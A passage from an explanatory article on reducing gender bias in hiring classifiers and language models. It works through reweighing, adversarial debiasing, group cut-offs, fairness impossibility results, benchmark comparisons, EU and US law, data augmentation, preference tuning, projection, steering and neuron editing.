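The product at the start is the share of records the combination would make up if gender and hiring were unrelated. Half of the applicants were women and the firm hired 45% of all applicants, so hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the records. They actually make up 15%, so each of their records gets a weight of 22.5 ÷ 15 = 1.5.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
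|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Rejected men | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Hired women | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Rejected women | 70 | about 0.79 | 55 |

Both weighted hiring rates are now 45%. Reweighting also deals with the proxies in the earlier example, where managers chose purely by gender and the model learned to mark down career gaps and school volunteering. In the weighted records, the hiring rate is 45% for people with one of these features, both or neither, so the model no longer learns to mark them down.

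In other cases, reweighing does nothing. Suppose the firm had hired exactly the people who held a required license, 60 men and 30 women. Whatever the weights, every license holder in the records would still be a hire and everyone else a rejection, so the model would select the license holders and the selection rates would stay at 60% and 30%. Reweighing also can't help a group that the firm has never hired from. If the records included two nonbinary applicants, both rejected, there would be no successful application to give extra weight.

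Kamiran and Calders also tested a more intrusive method called massaging, which changes some of the recorded outcomes. It relabels the rejected women and hired men whose model scores are closest to the borderline. The number of changes in each group is the gap in hiring rates times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total: 0.3 × 100 × 100 ÷ 200 = 15. Relabeling 15 rejected women as hired and 15 hired men as rejected leaves 45 hires of each gender.

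These methods were tested on 48,842 US census records to predict who earned over $50,000. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of simple questions, predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Deleting gender from the data left the gap at 16.7 points. A variant of reweighing that duplicates some borderline records and removes others cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing gave a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap than the methods that focused on borderline cases.

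Deleting gender did roughly halve the gap on Dutch census data, from 34.9 to 17.9 points. The effect depends on how much the remaining features reveal about gender, so a firm can't know it without testing.

### Penalties and adversaries during training

Ordinary training tries to minimize prediction errors. An engineer can add a penalty for unequal selection, so that training minimizes

error rate + λ × difference in selection rates,

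where λ sets how much the difference matters. A classifier that copies the firm's records makes no errors but has a difference of 0.3, so its total is 0.3λ. One that selects 45 men and 45 women, taking past hires first, disagrees with the records about 15 men and 15 women. Its error rate is 0.15 and its difference is zero. Training will therefore prefer equal selection once λ is above 0.5.

A constraint limits the difference instead of penalizing it. If the firm allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points, the most accurate solution selects 50 men and 40 women, with an error rate of 10%. Closing the gap greatly reduces accuracy here because the copying classifier's predictions were all certain. Real models make many uncertain predictions, and Kamiran and Calders found that changing the least certain decisions first reduces accuracy considerably less.

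Selection rates are awkward to optimize directly because they change abruptly when an applicant's score crosses the cut-off. Engineers often penalize a smoother substitute, such as the correlation between gender and the score, and then have to check that the gap between men's and women's selection rates has closed too.

A model that can't see gender may also meet the limit by using a trait that is more common among women. In the firm's records, 50 women and 10 men had volunteered at a school. Giving extra credit for volunteering would raise the number of women selected, but it wouldn't help the other 50 women and would help 10 men for no good reason.

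In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) replaced the fixed penalty with a second model, called an adversary. The main model predicts the outcome, and the adversary predicts the person's gender from the main model's prediction. Training adjusts the main model to make its own predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate.

An adversary could guess "man" for everyone the copying classifier selects and "woman" for everyone else. It would correctly identify 60 men and 70 women, or 65% of the applicants. If the classifier selected 45 men and 45 women, the same strategy would be right only half the time. To aim for equalized odds instead, the engineer also gives the adversary the recorded outcome, so the main model is penalized only if its decision reveals more about gender than the recorded outcome does.

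In adversarial debiasing, the main model may learn to defeat one particular adversary while still using gender. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) describe existing versions as only partly effective and often unstable. Even after the main model was trained against several adversaries at once, a separately trained model could generally still detect the private information. The researchers reduced bias and made training more stable by forcing the adversaries to detect different signals.

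### Different cut-offs for women and men

The firm could also leave the model alone and change how it uses the scores. Suppose a model sorts the 200 past applicants into three bands:

| Score | Hired men | Rejected men | Hired women | Rejected women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Middle | 9 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Low | 3 | 20 | 6 | 56 |

If the system selects everyone in the high band, its true-positive rate is 80% for men (48 of 60) and 50% for women (15 of 30). Its false-positive rate is 20% for men and about 6% for women.

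Hardt and colleagues proposed a correction that allows a different cut-off for each gender. If the system also selects women in the middle band, its selections include 24 of the 30 hired women and 14 of the 70 rejected women. The true-positive rate is then 80% and the false-positive rate 20% for both genders, which satisfies equalized odds. The number of women selected doubles from 19 to 38, the number of men stays at 56, and accuracy measured against the records falls from 80.5% to 80%.

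Often, though, no pair of cut-offs equalizes both rates, and the method then has to use a lottery for some cases. Hardt and colleagues note that the weaker standard of equal opportunity, which compares only true-positive rates, doesn't need a lottery.

Group cut-offs are attractive to a firm that bought its model from someone else, because they require no retraining. But they visibly treat people with the same score differently. A man in the middle band is rejected and a woman in the same band gets an interview, although the firm had hired similar shares of both in the past (43% and 47%).

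### Why a system cannot pass every test

The corrected system's selections are less reliable for women than for men, at least when measured against the firm's past decisions. Of the 56 men it selects, the firm had hired 48, or 86%. Of the 38 women, the firm had hired 24, or 63%. This share, called precision, was 86% for men and 79% for women with the single cut-off, so equalizing the error rates widened the gap.

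Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose the firm wants 80% precision and a 20% miss rate for both genders, where a 20% miss rate means that the system overlooks one in five of the people the firm had hired.

For men, the system has to select 48 of the 60 past hires. If those 48 are to be 80% of its selections, it must select 60 men in all, including 12 of the 40 whom the firm rejected. The false-positive rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. For women, it selects 24 of the 30 past hires and 30 women in all, including six of the 70 whom the firm rejected. The false-positive rate is 6 ÷ 70, or about 8.6%. In general, with p as the share of a group that has the favorable outcome (its base rate),

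false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, only the term with p can differ, so unequal base rates always lead to unequal false-positive rates. The size of the gap depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 60% and 55%, the false-positive rates would be 30% and 24%.

Chouldechova studied software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A false positive there means the software wrongly marks someone as likely to commit another crime, so unequal false positive rates are much more serious than in hiring, where a false positive is an undeserved interview.

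*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. It starts from calibration, which means that a score can be read as a probability: of the women with a score of 0.7, 70% have the favorable outcome, and the same goes for the men. The scores within each group then add up to the number of people in it with that outcome. Now suppose also that the average score of past hires, y, is the same for women and men, and so is the average score of rejected applicants, x. For the firm's records, this gives

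men: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6
women: 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so the model gives every past hire a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. A model can't meet all of these conditions unless its predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal.

These results explain how a vendor can be right that its software has equal precision while a critic is right that the same software has unequal error rates. The proofs don't settle which measure matters more. An employer will probably care most about precision, while a capable applicant has more reason to care about the miss rate. The proofs also don't justify every gap, since the gaps in a real system can easily be larger than the proofs require.

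### How often the methods work

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately. It tested them with seven kinds of model on eight prediction tasks, three concerning gender and the rest race or age. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, on average across four fairness measures. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. Fairness and predictive performance both got worse in 25% of cases.

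Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then searches for a good balance between accuracy and fairness, gave the best trade-off more often than any other method, but in only 30% of scenarios. Reweighing was the most dependable, either improving both fairness and performance or achieving a good trade-off in 77% of cases. A trade-off counted as good if it beat the crude strategy of replacing some decisions at random with the most common answer.

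The 46% figure somewhat understates how well the methods work, because one of the four measures was the gap in overall error rates, which most of them don't target. They narrowed that gap in 24% of cases, compared with 59% for the gap in selection rates. Many failures also came from judging a method on a gap it wasn't set to close. One method changes the model's least certain decisions to favor the disadvantaged group. When set to equalize selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the selection gap in only 1.3% of cases. When set to equalize error rates, it did so in 32%. A firm that knows which gap it wants to close can therefore expect better results than the average.

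*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested eight methods on 32 combinations of a task and a model to see who gains and who loses. The table shows the average share of people in each group who received the favorable prediction, with groups defined by gender, race or age.

| Method | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Difference in points |
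|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 |
| Equalized-odds correction | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |

Reweighing lowered the advantaged group's rate about as much as it raised the disadvantaged group's. Adversarial debiasing mostly lowered the advantaged group's rate and barely helped the disadvantaged group. Earlier studies of image and language systems had found methods that did worse, achieving equality by lowering performance for everyone.

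Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as a zero-sum trade-off and warn that people may resist fairness measures that they see as taking something from them. As an alternative, they applied one method only to the disadvantaged group. This left the other group's results unchanged and raised the overall selection rate by an average of just one percentage point compared with applying the method to everyone. The approach might suit a lender that can approve a few more loans, but it can't help a firm with 90 vacancies, where every additional woman hired means one fewer man.

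*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures on gender. The table gives some of its results for predicting high incomes, using US census data, and whether defendants will avoid reoffending, using the COMPAS dataset. The gaps between women and men are in percentage points.

| Method | Census: accuracy | Census: selection gap | Census: true-positive gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: selection gap | COMPAS: true-positive gap |
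|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6% | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| Equalized-odds correction | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Changing uncertain decisions | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 | 64.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.1% | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Adversarial debiasing nearly closed the selection gap on the census data but more than doubled the true-positive gap. The base rates probably explain this. 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, so a model that selects men and women at similar rates has to pick a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men. On COMPAS, the same method widened both gaps.

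Correlation tuning, which adjusts the statistical links between gender and the other data before training, did well on COMPAS and barely reduced accuracy on either dataset, but it closed only about a quarter of the selection gap on the census data. An engineer who saw the results for only one dataset could easily choose the wrong method for the other.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace these classifiers. They turned each record into a sentence and gave GPT-4o mini 16 examples, using eight strategies for choosing and labeling them. The traditional methods were more accurate, and their selection gaps were about half as large on average. On the census data, they also did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, because the traditional methods learned from the whole training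 set. Training a language model on the full set substantially improved its results, but didn't make it significantly fairer than the traditional methods.

Li and colleagues found a likely reason why earlier studies had reported better results for language models. Those studies used test sets with equal numbers of women and men and equal proportions of favorable outcomes. When Li and colleagues switched from such a set to a random sample of the census data, the language model's average selection gap more than doubled. A balanced test set leaves out the unequal base rates that make the fairness measures conflict.

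In comparisons on images, too, no method has been best in every case. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that carefully tuned ordinary training could match or beat methods designed for fairness. On several datasets, randomly altering the training pictures improved both fairness and accuracy, although this technique wasn't designed to reduce bias. A claim that a fairness method works is therefore weak if the researchers compared it only with a poorly tuned ordinary model.

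### When the records are prejudiced

All of these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, but the firm's recorded outcomes may be biased. Suppose again that 60 of the women were as capable as the 60 hired men, and that the managers turned away half of these women.

The system with group cut-offs satisfied equalized odds by selecting 24 of the 30 hired women and 14 of the 70 rejected ones. Thirty of those 70 were capable. If the 14 are typical of the 70, six of them are capable. The system then selects 30 of the 60 capable women, or 50%, compared with 80% of the capable men. Even if all 14 were capable, it would select only 63% of the capable women.

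Demographic parity ignores the recorded outcomes, but enforcing it assumes that the gap is unfair. If the gap arose because fewer women had a required license, selecting 45 people of each gender would give jobs to 15 women who couldn't legally do them.

Reweighing and massaging also rely on an assumption about what caused the gap in hiring rates. Both keep total hires at 90, as though the managers had hired too many men as well as too few women. Massaging would relabel 15 capable men as rejections and correct at most half of the 30 unfair decisions. An accurate correction would relabel the 30 capable women as hires and leave the men's labels unchanged, making both hiring rates 60%. Equal base rates would also remove the conflict between precision and error rates.

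Prejudiced records also change what a loss of accuracy means. A system that selected all 60 capable men and all 60 capable women would agree with only 85% of the firm's records, while one that copied the managers would agree with all of them. Kamiran and Calders make the related point that historical hiring labels only partly represent what the model should learn. The census data, by contrast, record what people actually earned, so a wrong prediction there is a real error, even if unfair pay helped to produce the income.

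To find the 30 women, the firm could have new assessors review a random sample of rejected applications with the names removed, or compare past decisions with the results of a skills test. Either would probably be more useful than a better algorithm, although the new assessors may share some of the old prejudices.

### Gender data and the law

Reweighing, penalties and adversaries need gender data only during training, but group cut-offs need the gender of every new applicant. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the standard method assumes this information is correct.

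Suppose the firm guesses gender from names and misclassifies a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men, regardless of their scores. Those women face the stricter cut-off and those men the easier one, so the true-positive rates become 74% for women and 83% for men. These rates are still much closer than the original 50% and 80%, but the misclassified women lose the benefit of the lower cut-off, and the method has no cut-off for nonbinary applicants.

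The European Union has made it easier to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, could process "special categories" of personal data for this purpose. The regulation's Article 4a keeps that permission and extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

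The permission is exceptional and applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate for the task. The firm must limit reuse and access, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. National Law Review reports that in January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies called for a narrow scope and robust safeguards.

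Gender as such is not one of the special categories in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. An employer that only wants to compare women with men therefore doesn't need Article 4a, though it still has to follow the ordinary rules on personal data. The article matters if the employer wants to check whether its system treats women of one ethnic group worse than others. The deletion rule fits a one-time correction, such as reweighing, better than group cut-offs that need the data for every new decision.

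A correction can be unlawful even when use of the data is permitted. Discrimination law often prohibits treating individuals differently by gender, even when the statistics support it. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, despite evidence that male drivers have more accidents. A lower cut-off for women could face a similar objection. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for women and men on employment-related tests. A firm that argued a résumé score isn't such a test would be taking a considerable legal risk.

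Kamiran and Calders treat separate cut-offs for men and women as a theoretical best case, but choose methods that use gender only during training. A reweighed model applies one rule to everyone, so an employer can probably defend it more easily than separate cut-offs. A rejected man could still object that the employer considered gender when building the model, and the employer would have a stronger answer if it could show that the old records were unfair.

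## Removing stereotypes from a language model's data and internal representations

A hiring classifier learns from records that list each applicant's gender and outcome, so an engineer can see what to reweight, but a language model learns from billions of sentences without those labels. To remove gender stereotypes from a language model, engineers can rewrite the text it learns from, train the finished model further, or change the numbers it computes while it runs. Changes to the original text are the most expensive to test, so most research has focused on finished models.

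### Swapping gendered words in the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each gendered sentence with the gendered words swapped:

- Original: "The nurse said she had finished her shift."
- Added copy: "The nurse said he had finished his shift."

In the earlier example, "she" followed "nurse" 70 times and "he" 30 times. After the swapped copies are added, each pronoun appears 100 times, so a model fitted to the new text gives each a probability of 50%. The same happens for every occupation, whatever the original split. Engineers who use this method therefore choose an even split as their baseline rather than the split in the actual workforce.

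A program that swaps gendered words can't always find the right replacement. "Her" should become "his" in "her shift" but "him" in "the doctor called her". If the program swaps only pronouns, "Mary said she was tired" becomes "Mary said he was tired". If it swaps names too, it needs a list of matching pairs, and the new name may suggest a different age or ethnicity. The program will also turn true sentences about Marie Curie into false ones.

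Languages with grammatical gender are harder still. In Spanish, changing "la enfermera está cansada" (the nurse is tired) to "el enfermero está cansado" alters three words. "La mesa está rota" (the table is broken) has to stay the same, because a table's gender is only grammatical. The program therefore has to identify which nouns refer to people and which other words must agree with them.

### When a small model picks up bias

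Even BERT, a small, early Google model, takes over 500 hours to train on a graphics processor. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut this to about 30 hours with a similar model that learns from only 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The training text included transcripts of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Male terms appeared in it about twice as often as female ones.

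The researchers measured bias with two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and to a version that goes against the stereotype. A model scores 50 if it prefers each version half the time. Both tests also cover race, religion and other characteristics, so the combined score isn't specific to gender.

The model picked up bias early in training, while its grammar and knowledge of the world improved more gradually. Trhlik and colleagues therefore think the bias probably comes from stereotypes and from imbalances in who and what the text covers.

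The researchers then trained the same model on text augmented with the swapped sentences. These made the training data about 59% larger, so the researchers also trained a control model on text with an equal number of randomly duplicated sentences. Augmentation clearly reduced bias, while random duplication reduced it only slightly. The augmented model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up. Four repeat runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

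The control matters because models that are better at language also tend to score higher on bias, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. A method could therefore appear to reduce stereotypes just by making the model worse at language.

The researchers' account of the timing is not entirely consistent. They say bias levels off early in ordinary training, but also that augmentation keeps it from growing steadily. The experiments show that correcting the data from the start works in this model, but not that a correction halfway through training would fail.

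A more flexible method than simple swapping used a second language model to rewrite the text, randomly changing references to gender and race. It reduced bias more than swapping did and slightly improved the model's language skills. The researchers suggest that the rewriting added variety and perhaps repaired some badly written sentences.

### Filtering out toxic text

Developers can also delete objectionable text. Automatic classifiers flagged about 3.4% of the sentences in the small model's training data as toxic or hateful. When Trhlik and colleagues removed them all, bias fell significantly and performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic content itself seems to have contributed to the bias.

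The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model, rewrite the toxic sentences in inoffensive language. This reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten sentences contained the larger model's own biases.

Toxicity filters leave most gender stereotypes in place. "The nurse said she had finished her shift" is polite, so a filter would keep sentences like it. A filter could also delete harmless text about groups that people often insult, because insults and ordinary discussion of them share many words.

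It is uncertain how far these results apply to modern chatbots, because the small model fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. It responded to corrections much as BERT did, with a correlation of 0.98, but that figure comes from only a handful of methods. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods and then testing those methods on larger models.

### Further training on examples and preferences

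A developer with a finished model can train it further on sentences written to counter stereotypes. Another option is preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In a common version, direct preference optimization, the training penalty for each pair is

−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where r is the logarithm of the reply's new probability divided by its probability in the original model, β sets the strength of the training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The penalty falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula refers to women or men, so the effect on stereotypes depends entirely on the pairs.

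*Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods. BiasDPO uses preferences between biased and unbiased replies, GenderAlign uses preferences specifically about gender, and SynDebias uses machine-written examples. The table shows results for two small open models. The first two columns give accuracy on BBQ's gender questions, one for questions where the text leaves the answer unclear and one for questions where the text states it. The third shows how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence on CrowS-Pairs, and the last gives average accuracy on science, arithmetic and everyday reasoning.

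| Model and method | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Stereotyped sentence preferred | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no correction | 92.4% | 89.4% | 59.1% | 73.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, BiasDPO | 95.7% | 86.9% | 59.4% | 73.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, SynDebias | 87.1% | 89.3% | 59.4% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, GenderAlign | 87.2% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no correction | 75.0% | 81.2% | 63.4% | 75.5% |
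| Llama 3.1 8B, BiasDPO | 80.3% | 81.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynDebias | 72.8% | 81.8% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GenderAlign | 35.2% | 39.3% | 61.6% | 67.9% |

BiasDPO made both models answer more often that the text didn't give the answer, but barely changed which sentences they gave a higher probability. This fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that developers' training leaves the underlying associations in place. The loss of general ability was also hard to predict, as BiasDPO lowered Llama's score by 8 points but didn't lower Phi-4-mini's.

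After GenderAlign training, Llama did little better on BBQ than random guessing among three options. It still solved 78% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 84% before, so the training may have damaged its handling of BBQ's question format more than its reasoning. The team that tested these rival methods also had its own method to promote, and the original developers might have got better results.

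### Projecting out a gender direction

The classic way to change a model's internal numbers comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 work on word embeddings. They found a direction g in the embedding that separates words like "she" from words like "he", and scaled it to length 1. For a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they replaced its vector v with

v − (v · g)g.

The product v · g measures how far the word's vector v lies along the gender direction g, and the subtraction sets that distance to zero. The method leaves words such as "woman" and "grandmother" unchanged because gender is part of their meaning.

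In the invented counts from earlier, the vector for "nurse" was (70, 30, 80, 0), where the first two numbers counted "her" and "his". If g runs from "his" to "her", it is (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and v · g is 40/√2. Subtracting the projection, (20, −20, 0, 0), leaves (50, 50, 80, 0). The cosine of "nurse" with "woman" falls from 0.80 to 0.66, and its cosine with "man" rises from 0.49 to 0.66. "Engineer" becomes (50, 50, 0, 70), and its cosine is 0.61 with both "woman" and "man".

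Words that used to lean female are still close together, though, because their other columns are similar. Suppose "midwife" started as (90, 10, 70, 0). The projection turns it into (50, 50, 70, 0), which has a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with "nurse" but only 0.51 with "engineer". A program given the former leanings of a few words can therefore guess the rest.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that this happens in real embeddings. After the correction, a word's neighbors still indicated whether the word had leaned male or female. Projection can therefore help a system that compares occupations directly with "man" and "woman", but it offers much less protection when another model, such as a résumé classifier, learns from the whole vector.

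### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods try to remove all the gender information that could be used by a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results.

Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in 2020, trains a classifier to predict gender from a model's internal representations, then removes the direction the classifier relies on. It repeats this with new classifiers until they can no longer predict gender. Trhlik and colleagues found that the gender version reduced bias in BERT and two smaller models. A version aimed at race did not reduce bias, and it lowered accuracy.

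LEACE, a more recent method, does not have to be applied repeatedly. Karvonen and Marks explain that it achieves perfect linear erasure by making the average vector the same for both groups. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, for example by logistic regression, is then no better at telling the groups apart than one that ignores the vectors.

This guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of classifier. Suppose one number in the vectors is 1 for half of the women, −1 for the other half and 0 for all the men. The average is zero for both genders, so logistic regression gives that number no weight. But a rule that checks whether the number is zero identifies everyone's gender correctly. Language models are nonlinear, so their later layers could learn to use such a pattern.

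The guarantee also covers only data like the labeled examples used to calculate the change. Researchers designed both methods mainly for systems that represent a text as one vector. A chatbot computes a separate vector for every word at every layer, and usually nobody has labeled those vectors by gender.

### Editing a model while it judges résumés

Researchers have adapted projection to chatbots by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Adding or removing a concept this way is called steering. Karvonen and Marks applied steering to the hiring prompts in which realistic details had produced bias despite explicit warnings against discrimination.

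They ran the models on short machine-written scenarios, such as credit and hiring decisions, that differed in the person's race or gender. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations, adjusted it for how much each number normally varies, and scaled it to a direction u of length 1. They then replaced every activation v with

v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. With b = 0, this is ordinary projection.

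The midpoint matters because zero may be an unusual value for the model. If prompts about women average 5 along the direction and prompts about men average 3, the edit moves both to 4, which is close to what the later layers normally receive. In preliminary tests, setting the value to zero worked for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but severely damaged the two Gemma 3 models, which sometimes could not give a valid answer.

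Editing toward the midpoint reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. The largest difference before editing was in race, where Mistral Small favored Black candidates by 11 points. Gender results followed the same pattern, though the effects were generally smaller. The directions came from names and explicit descriptions, but the edit also reduced racial bias when the models inferred race from a college alumni network.

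On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.5% for Gemma 3 12B and from 77.3% to 76.2% for Gemma 3 27B. The other two models lost less than half a point. In settings where the models had not been biased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is strong evidence that the method can work where warnings fail, but the method addresses only part of the hiring problem. Comparing the paired résumés couldn't reveal a penalty for career gaps, and the edit could leave one in place. An employer also needs access to the model's activations to make the edit, and companies selling commercial chatbots rarely provide it.

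### Finding and changing individual neurons

A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is one number. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons most responsible for stereotypes and set those neurons' activations to fixed values. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

The researchers first searched for words that make a model guess someone's gender, using sentences such as "The gender of this gentle person is…". They measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which for two options is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0.47 bits at 90:10. The words that made Llama 3.1 most certain of the gender included "gentle", "nurturing" and "cheerleader".

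Next, they calculated how much each neuron in the layer just before the output contributed to that certainty. To do this, they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its usual value in small steps and added up the effects. They then held the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value. A second version works in reverse, looking for neurons that make the model's choice of descriptive word depend on the person's gender.

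| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Forward | Backward | Llama 3.2 3B: before | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pronoun chosen (WinoBias) | 62.6% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 95.7% | 59.3% | 51.5% |
| Stereotyped word preferred (StereoSet, gender) | 77.3% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 82.4% | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| Clear BBQ questions answered correctly | 91.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 84.6% | 81.6% | 80.0% |

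The method nearly eliminated the bias in pronouns, perhaps because its search also has the model predict gender from a description, but it removed less than half of the excess preference for stereotyped words. It also lowered the models' accuracy by 2 to 5 points on questions whose text states the answer, averaged over questions about gender, nationality and religion. Prompting methods mostly lowered accuracy on these questions more.

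Researchers need to report such losses because a model that produced random words would look perfectly unbiased. An earlier neuron method made Llama 3.2 choose the stereotyped and opposite pronouns almost equally often, at 43.2% and 43.4%, but the model chose some other word in the remaining 13% of cases. On StereoSet's gender items, it chose a nonsensical word about a third of the time.

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, strengthened neurons instead of suppressing them. A neuron often has several functions, so switching it off can harm unrelated abilities. The researchers used 45 yes-or-no questions about gender, race and religion, such as whether gender influences problem-solving skills, to find the neurons that contributed most to the expected answers. They then multiplied those neurons' activations by 2 in two Llama models and by 3.5 in Qwen3 4B. In Llama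 3.1 8B, this affected only 138 neurons, or 0.03% of the total.

The CrowS-Pairs gender score, where 50 is neutral, improved from 79 to 67 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 78 to 59 for Qwen3 4B, but worsened slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 57 to 58. These figures can't be compared with those of Lan and colleagues, who reported a score of 57.5 for the uncorrected Qwen model on the same test and found Llama 3.1 more biased than Qwen.

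The paper gives a bias score for BBQ's clear questions but no accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any method made models worse at finding an answer stated in the text. Uncorrected Llama 3.1 had a bias score of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would mean that nearly all of its answers contradicted stereotypes. A model that answered every question correctly should score about zero, because stereotypes fit about half of the right answers. Lan and colleagues got 0.03 for the same model on this scale, so the two teams probably calculated the score differently.

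Pan and colleagues also measured general ability with four tests of science and common sense, and several of the rival methods lowered accuracy considerably. BiasEdit, which rewrites some of a model's parameters, cut Llama 3.2's score on one science test from 51% to 29% when used against gender stereotypes. The paper marks losses of at least 5% of the original score as substantial, and Pan and colleagues' own method has none. But four of its twelve results are losses of between 4.8% and 5%, or about 3 to 4 percentage points, so the difference from some rivals is smaller than the markings suggest.

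### Reducing the influence of a stated stereotype

Lan and colleagues propose a method called Acmite, which targets the mutual information between a stereotype and a model's output, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. For example, if adding "women lack technical competence" to a prompt doesn't change how the model continues an unrelated task, the stereotype has no influence on that output.

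The researchers had a language model extract 3,953 stereotypes from existing collections and write a fair counterpart for each, for example that technical competence depends on individual skills. During training, the model continues the same text with and without the stereotype. Training penalizes the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

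If the stereotype raises the probability of "he" from 50% to 80%, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence is zero when the stereotype doesn't change the probabilities. A second penalty moves the answers the model gives with the stereotype toward those it gives with the fair counterpart, and a third term preserves performance on ordinary tasks.

These steps train a small add-on and leave the original model unchanged. The add-on switches on only when a prompt is similar enough to one of the collected stereotypes.

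| Model | Stereotyped sentence preferred: before | After | General ability: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1% | 55.6% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.2% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 59.4% | 75.5% | 74.3% |

Accuracy on clear BBQ questions rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points for all three models. The reductions in bias are modest. If the test had 320 sentence pairs, which is consistent with the percentages, the preferences changed by a net 11 pairs for Phi-4-mini, 4 for Qwen3 and 13 for Llama.

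General ability held up largely because the add-on was active for only about 1% of the science and arithmetic questions. When the researchers left it on all the time, Phi-4-mini's average fell 5 points, to about 68%. The switch could also miss important cases. For example, a résumé with a woman's name and a career gap contains no stereotype, so it might not resemble the collected statements closely enough to activate the correction.

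### When a model should treat women and men differently

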